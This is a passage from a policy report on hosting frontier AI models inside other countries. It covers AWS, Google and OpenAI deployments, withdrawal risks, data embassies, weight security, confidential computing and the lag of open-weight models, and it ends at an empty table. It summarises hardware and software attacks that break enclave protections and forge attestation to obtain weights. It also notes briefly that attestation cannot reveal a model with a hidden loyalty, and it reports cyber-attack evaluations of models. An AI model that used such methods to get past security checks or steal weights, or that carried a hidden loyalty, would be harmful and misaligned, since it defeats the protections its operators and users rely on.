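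Customers can choose from Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, comes only in a limited number of regions. AWS also offers OpenAI models in its factories, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) notes that the choice of models will vary by country. AWS's ordinary cloud has carried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, but a factory in a particular country may not get it.

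Each factory stays connected to one of AWS's ordinary cloud regions. The customer's administrators manage it through that region's website and programming interfaces, where it appears beside the region's own data centres. Questions and answers stay on site unless the customer links its work to a service in the region. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of running a factory without a network connection.

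At the launch, Amazon said that the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and Brazil's state-controlled oil company Petrobras were "looking to" bring Claude on site. Wheatley writes that Akbank already uses the service, but Amazon's more cautious wording is probably right. AWS is also building a factory for Humain, a Saudi AI company.

Several organisations can share a factory. Amazon's examples are agencies in a national AI programme and research institutions in one industry. A few small neighbouring states could perhaps share one too, with AWS as their host, if they could agree on which country would house it.

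### Google's disconnected Gemini

Google also sells a version with no outside connection, called Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. Gemini became generally available on it on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The system runs on hardware that Google supplies, and someone has to download the software elsewhere and bring it in. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, the smallest working system is four racks, and prices for an evaluation set-up start at $300,000 a month.

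The models Google offers for on-site systems are not always its largest. In 2025 it listed both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) mentions only the latest Flash models, which are faster and cheaper.

Gupta and Haridas's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* names NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces and Britain's Ministry of Defence as users of the disconnected cloud, though not necessarily of Gemini. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government agencies among the early adopters of Gemini.

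Gupta and Haridas add that a customer can have a local partner, rather than Google, operate the disconnected cloud, but Gemini appears to be an exception. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, customers get Google's generative models only where Google operates the site. They receive no licence to the models and may not download any part of them. A defence ministry that wanted its own contractor to run the machines would have to give up Gemini or negotiate different terms.

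### OpenAI's country deals and Los Alamos

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to build data centres abroad with partner governments. The programme's largest project, Stargate UAE, is a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The site would mainly be a regional base for OpenAI's own services, so the Emirates would gain nearby capacity and influence over a valuable asset but would not receive a copy of a model.

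A local company has a larger role in a German project. In September 2025 OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, which they planned to launch in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it in Germany on Microsoft's cloud technology. German officials would deal with a German operator, but the model and much of the software beneath it would still come from American companies.

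Under a January 2025 agreement, OpenAI let Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico run one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's own supercomputer, Venado, for scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The installation shows that a developer will send a closed model into a disconnected facility, but Los Alamos already guards nuclear secrets and belongs to the developer's own government, assurances that few foreign ministries could match.

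| Arrangement | Who controls the weights | Operator | Outside connection | Customers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | AWS and Anthropic, on the customer's premises | AWS | Management link to an AWS region | Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras have shown interest | On offer since 2 December 2026 |
| Gemini on Google's disconnected cloud | Google, on the customer's premises | Google | None | Three Singaporean agencies among the first | On sale since August 2025 |
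| Stargate UAE | OpenAI, for any model it runs there | OpenAI and Oracle | Yes | Users in the Emirates and the wider region | First 200 megawatts planned for 2026 |
| OpenAI model at Los Alamos | The laboratory guards its copy; OpenAI owns the model | The laboratory | Classified network only | Three American weapons laboratories | Installed in 2025 |

### What a local site changes

The clearest gain is privacy. A bank or ministry that national law bars from sending certain records abroad can use Claude on them for the first time. If the hardware works as AWS describes, the supplier can't read the records either. This protects them better than a contract under which the host receives the text and promises not to store it.

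The same privacy makes misuse harder for a developer to notice. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns of early 2026 by studying accounts and traffic. It would see much less if a customer collected millions of answers on the customer's own premises to train a model. Google's terms forbid using answers to create similar models, but on a disconnected site Google depends largely on the operators there to notice a breach. Developers may therefore keep their most dangerous models off such sites, or install automatic filters there.

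Developers have not always insisted on seeing users' traffic. Since August 2026, Amazon (2026) has offered vetted customers OpenAI's two Daybreak services for cyber defenders on its ordinary cloud. The design is meant to prevent anyone but the customer from reading the customer's questions and the model's answers. A national cyber agency could reasonably ask for the same models in an AI factory.

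The effect on American legal demands is less certain. The CLOUD Act, a US law, lets American authorities require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad. Cornelißen points out that AWS and Anthropic have not explained how this applies to a site whose contents AWS says it cannot read. A company can't easily produce text it has no means of reading, so the exposure to such demands is probably smaller than with ordinary hosting. A court could still ask for billing records or anything else the company's systems record.

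Running the model closer to the user saves little time. A question sent from Brazil to Virginia and its answer travel perhaps 20,000 kilometres of cable in all, which takes about a tenth of a second. A person who waits several seconds for a reply would not notice the difference, though an AI agent that makes a thousand requests in a row would save about 100 seconds. Most customers benefit more from the reserved chips, because no other user can take up that capacity at busy times.

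### What stays with the supplier

The supplier still decides which models each country gets and when. Cornelißen expects new Claude models to reach the factories when they appear in AWS's regions. Model retirements can probably apply there too, even though the machines are on the customer's premises.

The supplier's rules of use also apply to a model run inside the user's country. Google's standard terms for its disconnected service prohibit clinical use of generative AI but allow scheduling, administration and non-clinical research. A health ministry could buy the racks, install them in a hospital and still have no right to let doctors ask Gemini about a patient's treatment. If the ministry broke the security terms, Google could suspend the models immediately.

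Export controls may restrict a local site more than remote use, because a site abroad needs the model's weights, and export law applies much more clearly to weights than to a model's answers. The US government could still block the export of the weights with a private letter like the one it sent in June.

The chips may also need a licence. The November rule makes an exception for qualifying American companies, so local hosting could spread partly as a way to keep such a company in charge of the machines.

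### Would a disconnected site survive a withdrawal order?

If the US government again ordered a developer to cut off all foreigners, a customer using an AWS AI Factory would probably lose the model about as fast as an ordinary cloud user. The order would bind both AWS and Anthropic, and AWS would have a management link and its own staff on the site.

Google's disconnected system would not stop by itself after the order. Its racks would still have power and hold the model weights. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud from Google* says that Google can neither access the system remotely nor shut it down. Tarre (2026) also reported this claim in August, in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*.

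The first problem would be staffing. Gemini is available only with Google as its operator, so the staff who run it work for Google or on its behalf, and Google would have to tell them to stop. The state would need its own engineers who knew the system and had the passwords. Few customers will have trained such a team, since not needing one is a large part of what they pay for.

The contract would be a second safeguard. Google's customers must stop using its models and delete them when the service ends. A government could refuse, and an American court could not easily force it to comply on its own territory. But it would then be running a model it had no right to use, without repairs or spare parts, and other suppliers would be warier of dealing with it. A developer could also design the hardware to lock the weights unless the developer periodically renewed a key.

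In a short emergency, a state might accept all that, since keeping a hospital system working for another month would be worth a quarrel with Google. For a longer interruption, the best guide is Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate product that a local company operates. In France the operator is S3NS, which can block or reverse Google's updates. Gupta and Haridas write that such a site can run for up to 12 months after losing its connection to Google. The promise covers the cloud service in general and does not mention Gemini.

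Google also promises to fight a government's suspension order by every legal means available, and to let a qualified third party take over if Google becomes unable to operate. ITPro's *Google is getting serious on cloud sovereignty* reports a similar promise from Microsoft to go to court for its European customers. These commitments would help against a mistaken or unlawful order, but they would not keep a model running during the case unless a court suspended the order first. In June Anthropic withdrew its models within hours, and the first known lawsuit came 11 days later. An order aimed at the models themselves would probably also forbid handing them to a third party.

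A state that wants to be sure of keeping the model after a withdrawal therefore has to agree terms in advance. The contract could let the state's own cleared staff take over in an emergency and keep the last installed version for, say, six months. The US government would also have to approve this clause, because otherwise a later order would override it. Without an approved clause, a disconnected site protects the state well against a cut cable but gives it little protection against a US order to withdraw the model.

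### Data embassies

Some states have tried to solve a related problem by changing which country's law applies to a data centre. A data embassy is a data centre that holds a state's data in another country, under that state's control and with legal protection similar to an embassy's.

Estonia opened the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017. They needed a separate agreement because the 1961 convention on embassies does not mention data centres. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the government data centre without Estonia's permission, and may not search or seize what is there. Estonia keeps copies of its most important databases there so its government can keep working if an attack or an occupation disables the servers at home.

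Saudi Arabia wants to host data centres where foreign law applies. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which provides for three kinds of site. A foreign government could run a data centre for its own use under its own law, after signing a treaty with Saudi Arabia. A company could run one under a foreign state's law, if that state agreed. In the third and loosest arrangement, a cloud provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country, and Saudi courts would help enforce that country's orders.

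For hosted models, such laws could remove one danger, that the host country will search or seize the site. A small state with no secure building could place a Google system in Luxembourg, keep it under the small state's own law, and connect to it from home. A developer might also be more willing to send weights to the Gulf if local police had no right to enter the site.

Data embassies would not protect the user against withdrawal of the model. Estonia's arrangement works because Estonia owns the data stored there. In a data embassy that held Claude, the most valuable file, the model's weights, would belong to an American company, which must obey American orders wherever the file is. If the site were in the user's country but under American law, the user would also have given up its authority over the building.

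### Guarding weights on foreign soil

Every local installation puts another copy of the weights in a building the developer does not own. Google's terms make the customer responsible for much of the physical security. The customer must lock the rooms, watch the building, escort visitors, record who has custody of the equipment and keep the number of people with access small. If an unauthorized person gets in, the customer must tell Google promptly.

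These are sensible rules against burglars and dishonest employees, but the customer itself may try to steal the weights, and RAND's security levels mostly leave out that case. The state's intelligence service could control the doors, the power supply and the cables, and could examine the machines for as long as it liked. The main protection against such a customer is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted. Developers that doubt this protection will limit which countries get their best models. Anthropic already does this with Fable, though it may have other reasons.

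The developer and the user state are likely to disagree about who should staff the site. AWS is willing to agree on nationality or security clearance requirements for the local staff. A user state will want its own citizens, whom its security service has vetted and whom no foreign government can order home. The developer will see them as the easiest people for the user state to pressure. Mixed teams in which nobody works alone would reassure both sides somewhat, but would cost more.

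An open seizure of the weights is easier to detect than a secret copy but harder to prevent, because the user state or an invader could send in soldiers. The operators would therefore want a way to wipe the weights in seconds. The user state would have good reason to object, since the developer could use the same mechanism to end the service immediately.

War has already damaged data centres of this kind. In the first days of March 2026, just after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, drones directly hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a site in Bahrain damaged it. AWS confirmed the strikes, reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from putting out fires, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. These reports are reliable because AWS had no reason to exaggerate its losses. It is less certain that the attackers targeted every building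 for the computers inside.

AWS spreads a normal cloud region over several groups of data centres so customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes in the Emirates damaged more than one group at once. An AI Factory in a single ministry building would have even less backup capacity. Stargate UAE and Humain's factory are in the same part of the world. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and impractical to bury.

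The advice to move elsewhere would also be useless to many of the customers local hosting is meant for. A bank or ministry that buys a local site because its records may not leave the country cannot send them to Frankfurt during a drone attack unless its parliament has already allowed it. Estonia did so in peacetime. A state that expects to need its model in a war would have to prepare in the same way, with a second installation in a safer country, a treaty to protect it and a contract that lets the developer's model run in both places.

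## Can hardware protect a host and a user who do not trust each other?

A developer that runs its model on someone else's machines wants to hide the weights, and a ministry that uses the model wants to hide its questions and the answers. The operator of the machines, which may be a cloud company or the user state itself, should not be able to see any of these.

Protecting both sides is hard because a chip normally computes on readable numbers. To produce a token, it multiplies the numbers representing the user's question by the model's weights, so both must be readable on the same machine at the same time. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open design for private AI services, notes that a provider that controls the hardware and software can ordinarily read everything it processes. Confidential computing is designed to confine the readable numbers to a part of the machine that the operator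 cannot inspect.

### The protected area and its signed report

The main processor reserves part of its memory for one program, or for a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). It encrypts whatever it writes to that memory with a key that the operator never gets. The operator can still start and stop the program but sees only encrypted data. The processor also switches off the debugging tools that normally let an administrator watch a program run. Intel sells this protection for virtual machines as TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects single programs.

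A large model also needs accelerators, the chips that do most of its arithmetic. NVIDIA's recent accelerators have their own protected mode, in which they receive encrypted data from the processor and decrypt it internally. The newest ones also encrypt the traffic between them when several run one model together.

Attestation lets someone check remotely that these protections are on. When the program starts, the processor computes its fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report on the machine's hardware and software, and signs the report with a key that the chip maker has certified. The recipient can then check that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches the expected program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that this proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code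 is correct.

The developer can make access to the weights depend on this check. It encrypts the weights before they leave its premises and keeps the decryption key on its own server, which releases the key only to a program with a satisfactory report.

### One exchange between a developer, a data centre and a ministry

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for such a service. Suppose an Estonian ministry wants to use an American developer's model in a data centre that a Finnish company runs. Under that design, the exchange could go as follows:

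1. The three parties read the source code of the program that will load and run the model. They agree on its fingerprint.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to Finland. The Finnish company stores a file it cannot read.
3. A machine in Finland starts the program in a protected area. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The machine sends the developer's key server a signed report containing the fingerprint and the public key.
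5. The server checks the report, locks the weights key with the public key and sends it back. Only the program has the private key that unlocks it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them into the accelerators.
7. The ministry's computer checks a report from the same program, then encrypts its question so that only the program can read it. The Finnish company passes along scrambled text.
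8. The model answers, and the program encrypts the answer for the ministry.

| Party | What it gains | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | The Finnish company and the ministry cannot read the weights | The chip makers, the program, and the Finnish company's physical security |
| Finnish company | It can show both customers that it cannot read their data | The chip makers, and a program it cannot watch while it runs |
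| Estonian ministry | Neither company can read its questions | The chip makers, the program, the Finnish company's physical security, and a connection that really ends at the machine it checked |

The parties must take care in agreeing on the program, because whoever builds it from the source code could add a back door. If the developer built it, the ministry could not rule out that the program copied its questions, and if the Finnish company built it, the developer could not rule out that the program copied its weights. One solution is a build process that always turns the same source code into the same file, so each party can build the program and compare results. The program contains no secrets, so the developer can let everyone inspect it.

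The developer must also remove old versions from the key server's list. Otherwise the operator could start a version with a known flaw, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. If the key server runs in the operator's own cloud, the operator may be able to get the key without touching the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that for SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key to stay inside protected hardware from the moment it is created.

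The developer cannot read the ministry's text to check for misuse, but it could put its filters inside the protected area if the ministry agrees to what, if anything, they report back. A filter that can block requests but reports only a monthly total would reveal little about the ministry's work.

### Apple's servers and AWS Nitro

Apple announced one of the best-known designs, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request for servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log, and outside researchers can examine the software. Apple said that the servers would keep no data from a request after answering it and that its staff could not log in to see the data. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address.

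At launch Apple designed the chips, ran the servers and supplied the models, so the design protected users from Apple but did not have to hide the model weights from a separate operator. A developer whose model runs in a foreign building needs both kinds of protection.

AWS makes a similar promise about Nitro, the hardware system that protects its AI Factories. It says "there is no mechanism for anyone at AWS to access customer data" on Nitro machines, and has written this commitment into its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that outsiders find such claims hard to verify, and the only outside check they cite is a 2023 review by NCC Group. Because AWS both designed and operates Nitro, customers are trusting AWS's engineering to restrain AWS's own staff. The promise also covers only AWS's staff, so it gives customers little assurance against a building's owner who opens the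 machine.

Other companies are moving the same way. In *Security Model*, the Canadian developer Cohere describes a service of its own that hides questions and answers from the operator of the infrastructure. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. It argues that protecting users' questions also helps protect the weights, since a thief would have to break the same defences to reach either.

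### How much the protection slows a model

Hardware protection no longer slows models much if engineers set it up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent in the amount of text a model could produce on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank as the machine handled more and longer requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the later H200.

The most detailed measurements cover the newer B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with protection on and off.

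| Work on NVIDIA B200 accelerators | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one accelerator, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Answering questions on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Answering questions with standard, untuned software | 30–40% in the worst cases |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

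The arithmetic runs at full speed, but encrypted communication causes a slowdown. Each instruction from the processor to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. A test program that sent 181 instructions for every step ran 2.4 times slower with protection on. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one package, the program ran only 4 per cent slower. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange results.

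A site that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected accelerators would have to buy about 31 more if protection reduced output by 3 per cent, but about 540 more if it reduced output by 35 per cent. A state should therefore ask for the loss to be measured on the software it will use.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, but NVIDIA also reports low performance losses, and Chrapek's university study found only slightly higher ones on older chips. A bigger limitation is that Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, whose eight accelerators have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total. A 2.8-terabyte model would need at least two machines. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect without losing speed, so the performance loss for the largest models may exceed 3 per cent.

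### Breaking in with a $50 device

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that put a small circuit board between a server's memory and the socket it plugs into. All three exploit a compromise that Intel and AMD made so that their server chips could encrypt far more memory than earlier chips. As a result, repeated data can leave recognisable patterns, and the processor cannot always tell whether its memory is up to date. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

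| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access; older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access; older DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel's keys for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system; current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's signing keys, secret keys on AMD machines, and a way to pass NVIDIA's checks falsely |
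| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software; current DDR5 memory | $159 | Protected memory on Intel TDX, and false attestation reports |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the equipment for the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the TEE.fail attack, says that earlier estimates for this kind of equipment ran to about $170,000. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts.

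Stealing a signing key does more damage than reading part of one program's memory. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign a false report on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different machine as their own and ran AI software with no protection. In the Finnish example, a thief could use a false report to get the developer's server to send the weights key to an ordinary computer, without breaking into the accelerators running the model.

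The DDRop attack works faster and leaves less evidence. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can install the device in minutes and do everything else through software. On Intel machines, the researchers made a virtual machine with a back door pass as a trusted one. They could also read another customer's protected memory, but only in TDX's default mode, not in its stronger optional one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack of its kind to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

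Chipmakers responded to the 2025 attacks mainly by saying that their products had never promised to stop someone with physical access. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept such attacks "out of scope". AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix for the TEE.fail attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a software update could not change how existing chips encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

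The makers have a fair point, since their technical documents did exclude these attacks. In a well-secured commercial data centre, guards and cameras provide the protection that the chip doesn't. But sellers often describe confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which can open its own servers.

### Attacks through software alone

Researchers have also broken these systems without physical access to the machine. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, which lets whoever controls a server's basic software infer what users ask a model running inside Intel TDX. TDXRay tracks which parts of memory the program uses while splitting a question into tokens. This splitting happens on the main processor, so protecting the accelerator does not prevent the attack. Hornetz and colleagues warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025.

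Better software can fix this leak. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says programs inside the protected area can prevent it by following the company's guidance. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a replacement for the vulnerable step that adds an acceptable delay. The ministry in the example should make sure the agreed program includes such a replacement.

AMD's design has had similar weaknesses. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that reads and changes protected memory on SEV-SNP and can also produce valid but false attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that lets privileged software extract protected data from inside AMD processors.

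Even after checking a genuine machine, a user can unknowingly send data to a compromised one, because the check covers the software and not the server's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes this weakness in how programs combine attestation with an encrypted connection, reporting research by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the problem. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

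New flaws are normal in complicated systems. A supplier can often repair a software flaw within weeks, but the repair cannot bring back questions or weights that have already leaked.

### When the user state owns the building

The AMD primer shows that the technology treats the company running a data centre as a possible enemy when it controls the software, but trusts it not to tamper with the running hardware. This is awkward because the same company usually controls both the machines' software and the building. Commercial cloud companies mostly deserve that trust, because an exposed attack on a customer could ruin their business, but an intelligence service has much less to lose.

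De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker could reach a server: data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by authorities. A state that owns the building could use any of these, by choosing the technicians, inspecting deliveries at customs or ordering the operator to open a cabinet. It could also pick a single machine out of hundreds and attack it with a device as cheap as DDRop.

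Who controls the building determines which secret is most exposed:

| Who controls the building | Risk to the weights | Risk to the ministry's questions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or its cloud company | Lowest, since the developer chooses who guards them | A dishonest host could tamper with the machines to read them |
| An independent company in a third country | Depends on the company and on that country's intelligence service | The same |
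| The user state | Highest, since the likeliest thief controls the doors | Low, apart from flaws or back doors in the supplier's equipment |

Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing the machines sign a certificate for each of its chips. Every server chip has a unique number, so a developer could refuse to send the key to the model's weights to any chip without such a certificate. This would stop a thief who attacks a similar server at home and forges a report that appears to come from the official site. The check adds only about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips.

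It would not stop the official site's owner. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the certified machines, which holds for a burglar but not for the state that owns them. If that state is the thief, the certificate still correctly confirms that the machine is in the state's building.

A developer could add defences that don't depend on the chip. Its own staff could guard the machines in sealed cabinets fitted with sensors that erase the keys if anyone opens them. It could deliver the machines itself and keep the key server in its home country, disconnected except when a machine needs to restart. These measures would make theft slower and more likely to leave evidence, which might deter a state that wanted to remain a customer. They would not give the developer control of the building if the host state decided to use force.

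Current server chips fall short of RAND's standard when the host is not trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND wants protected hardware at SL4 and SL5 to resist physical attack, which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. A developer should therefore send its most dangerous models only to sites whose owner it would trust even without the hardware protections. At other sites, confidential computing is a useful extra layer for models whose loss would be tolerable.

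### What even perfect hardware would leave open

Hardware cannot guarantee continued service. The operator can switch off the power, and when a machine next restarts, the developer can refuse to release the key that decrypts the weights. Control of the key protects the developer, but it also gives the developer's government another way to end the service. An ally could ask for trustees to control the key server, as they would control weights held in escrow. The trustees could then release the key only to an approved program at an approved site, so the ally could use the model without being able to read its weights. This would improve on ordinary escrow, but the weights would be only as safe as the site's physical security allowed.

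Users must also trust the chip makers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys that sign attestation reports, and all three are American. A government that fears US pressure on AI developers has to consider the same risk with chip makers. A maker that certified a fake machine as genuine could undermine every check in the exchange. There is no public evidence that any of them has done this, but a foreign ministry would find it very hard to detect.

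Attestation also cannot prove that a model behaves well. If a model had a hidden loyalty, a perfect report would show only that the right program had loaded it. Attestation does not automatically identify the model either. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program can load any model, so the program's fingerprint does not cover the weights. The parties could have the program compute a second fingerprint for the weights and include it in the report. The ministry could then confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month.

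*PAL*M* (2026) proposes attesting properties of a model, which could help a user check a developer's statements about a model the user cannot inspect. The check still depends on a good test of those properties, and the proposal does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* can hide a user's question from the host without requiring trust in any chip. It scrambles numbers so that the host can calculate with them and return a scrambled result that only the user can read.

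In a toy version, a ministry hides the numbers 12 and 5 by multiplying each by a secret key, 7, and sends the host 84 and 35. The host adds them and returns 119, which the ministry divides by 7 to get 17, the correct sum. The host can also multiply 84 by 35 and return 2,940, which the ministry divides by 7 twice to get 60, the correct product. The key here is easy to guess, but real systems use much stronger mathematics to the same effect.

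With such a system, the developer could keep its weights at home and run the model on encrypted questions it could not read, because only the ministry would hold the key. A circuit board in the server would reveal only the encrypted questions.

The obstacle is speed. Real systems add random noise to the scrambled numbers for security, and the noise grows with each calculation, so the host must repeatedly run a slow step to keep the result readable. A large model performs trillions of calculations to answer even a short question, including some that these systems handle badly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the method was not yet usable at the scale and speed AI models need.

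No developer appears to offer a frontier model under homomorphic encryption in 2026, so there is no market price to compare. Homomorphic programs have typically run thousands of times slower than ordinary ones, and sometimes far slower. At 10,000 times slower, an answer that now takes five seconds would take about 14 hours. Protected hardware adds a fraction of a second to the same answer. A government might accept this slowdown for a small, fixed calculation on very secret data, such as checking one name against a list, but not for a general assistant.

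## Do downloadable models make hosted access unnecessary?

Several developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to copy and run, and most of the leading developers that do so are Chinese. A state that runs one of these open-weight models on its own machines doesn't need a host, or special hardware to hide its questions from one. This limits what a host can ask for, because a state will accept inspections, rules of use and the risk of being cut off only in return for something it can't download.

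The lead of closed models over open-weight ones limits what a host can demand from its members, in money or in conditions. Suppose a host offers members the best model if they let it read their logs and promise not to train other models on the answers. A member that refuses, or that the host expels, can switch to the best open-weight model. If that model is three months behind, the host's worst penalty sets the member back by three months.

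### How long is the lead?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days earlier a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

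Raschka notes that developers may have had stronger models in private, but a user state can't rent those either. His figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months (CAISI 2026). The American government has an interest in the answer, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

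CAISI scores models with a method borrowed from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

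The size of the gap depended heavily on the task.

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 71% |

An official who wanted help with a statistics problem would hardly have noticed the difference. A cyber agency would have noticed it every day.

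### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

The most relevant test for a cyber agency took place in July 2026, after Kimi K3 launched but before its weights were released. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American testing institutes jointly tested the model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The test, ExploitBench, gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the strongest open-weight model until then.

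The final stage is to run any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated corporate network that the best closed models had successfully attacked six or seven times in ten. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed all 32 once in ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A real network would be harder to attack because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

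The comparison overstates what an ordinary hosted customer would lose by switching to Kimi K3. The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards off, but most customers can't turn those safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A ministry without vetted access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 on some security tasks than from a stronger closed model that refuses them.

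### The lead in autumn 2026

Later measurements also show that closed models have a longer lead in hacking than in general work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the general lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026, and likens the difference in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The lag was about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

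Britain's AISI had found a similar lag in hacking ability in the summer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from short tests of individual skills, and the seven-month estimate came from simulated attacks with many steps.

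Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the jobs they can finish and finds that open-weight models catch up with closed ones after about 4.4 months. It finds both kinds good enough for jobs that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is consistent with Epoch's.

| Who measured | What | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
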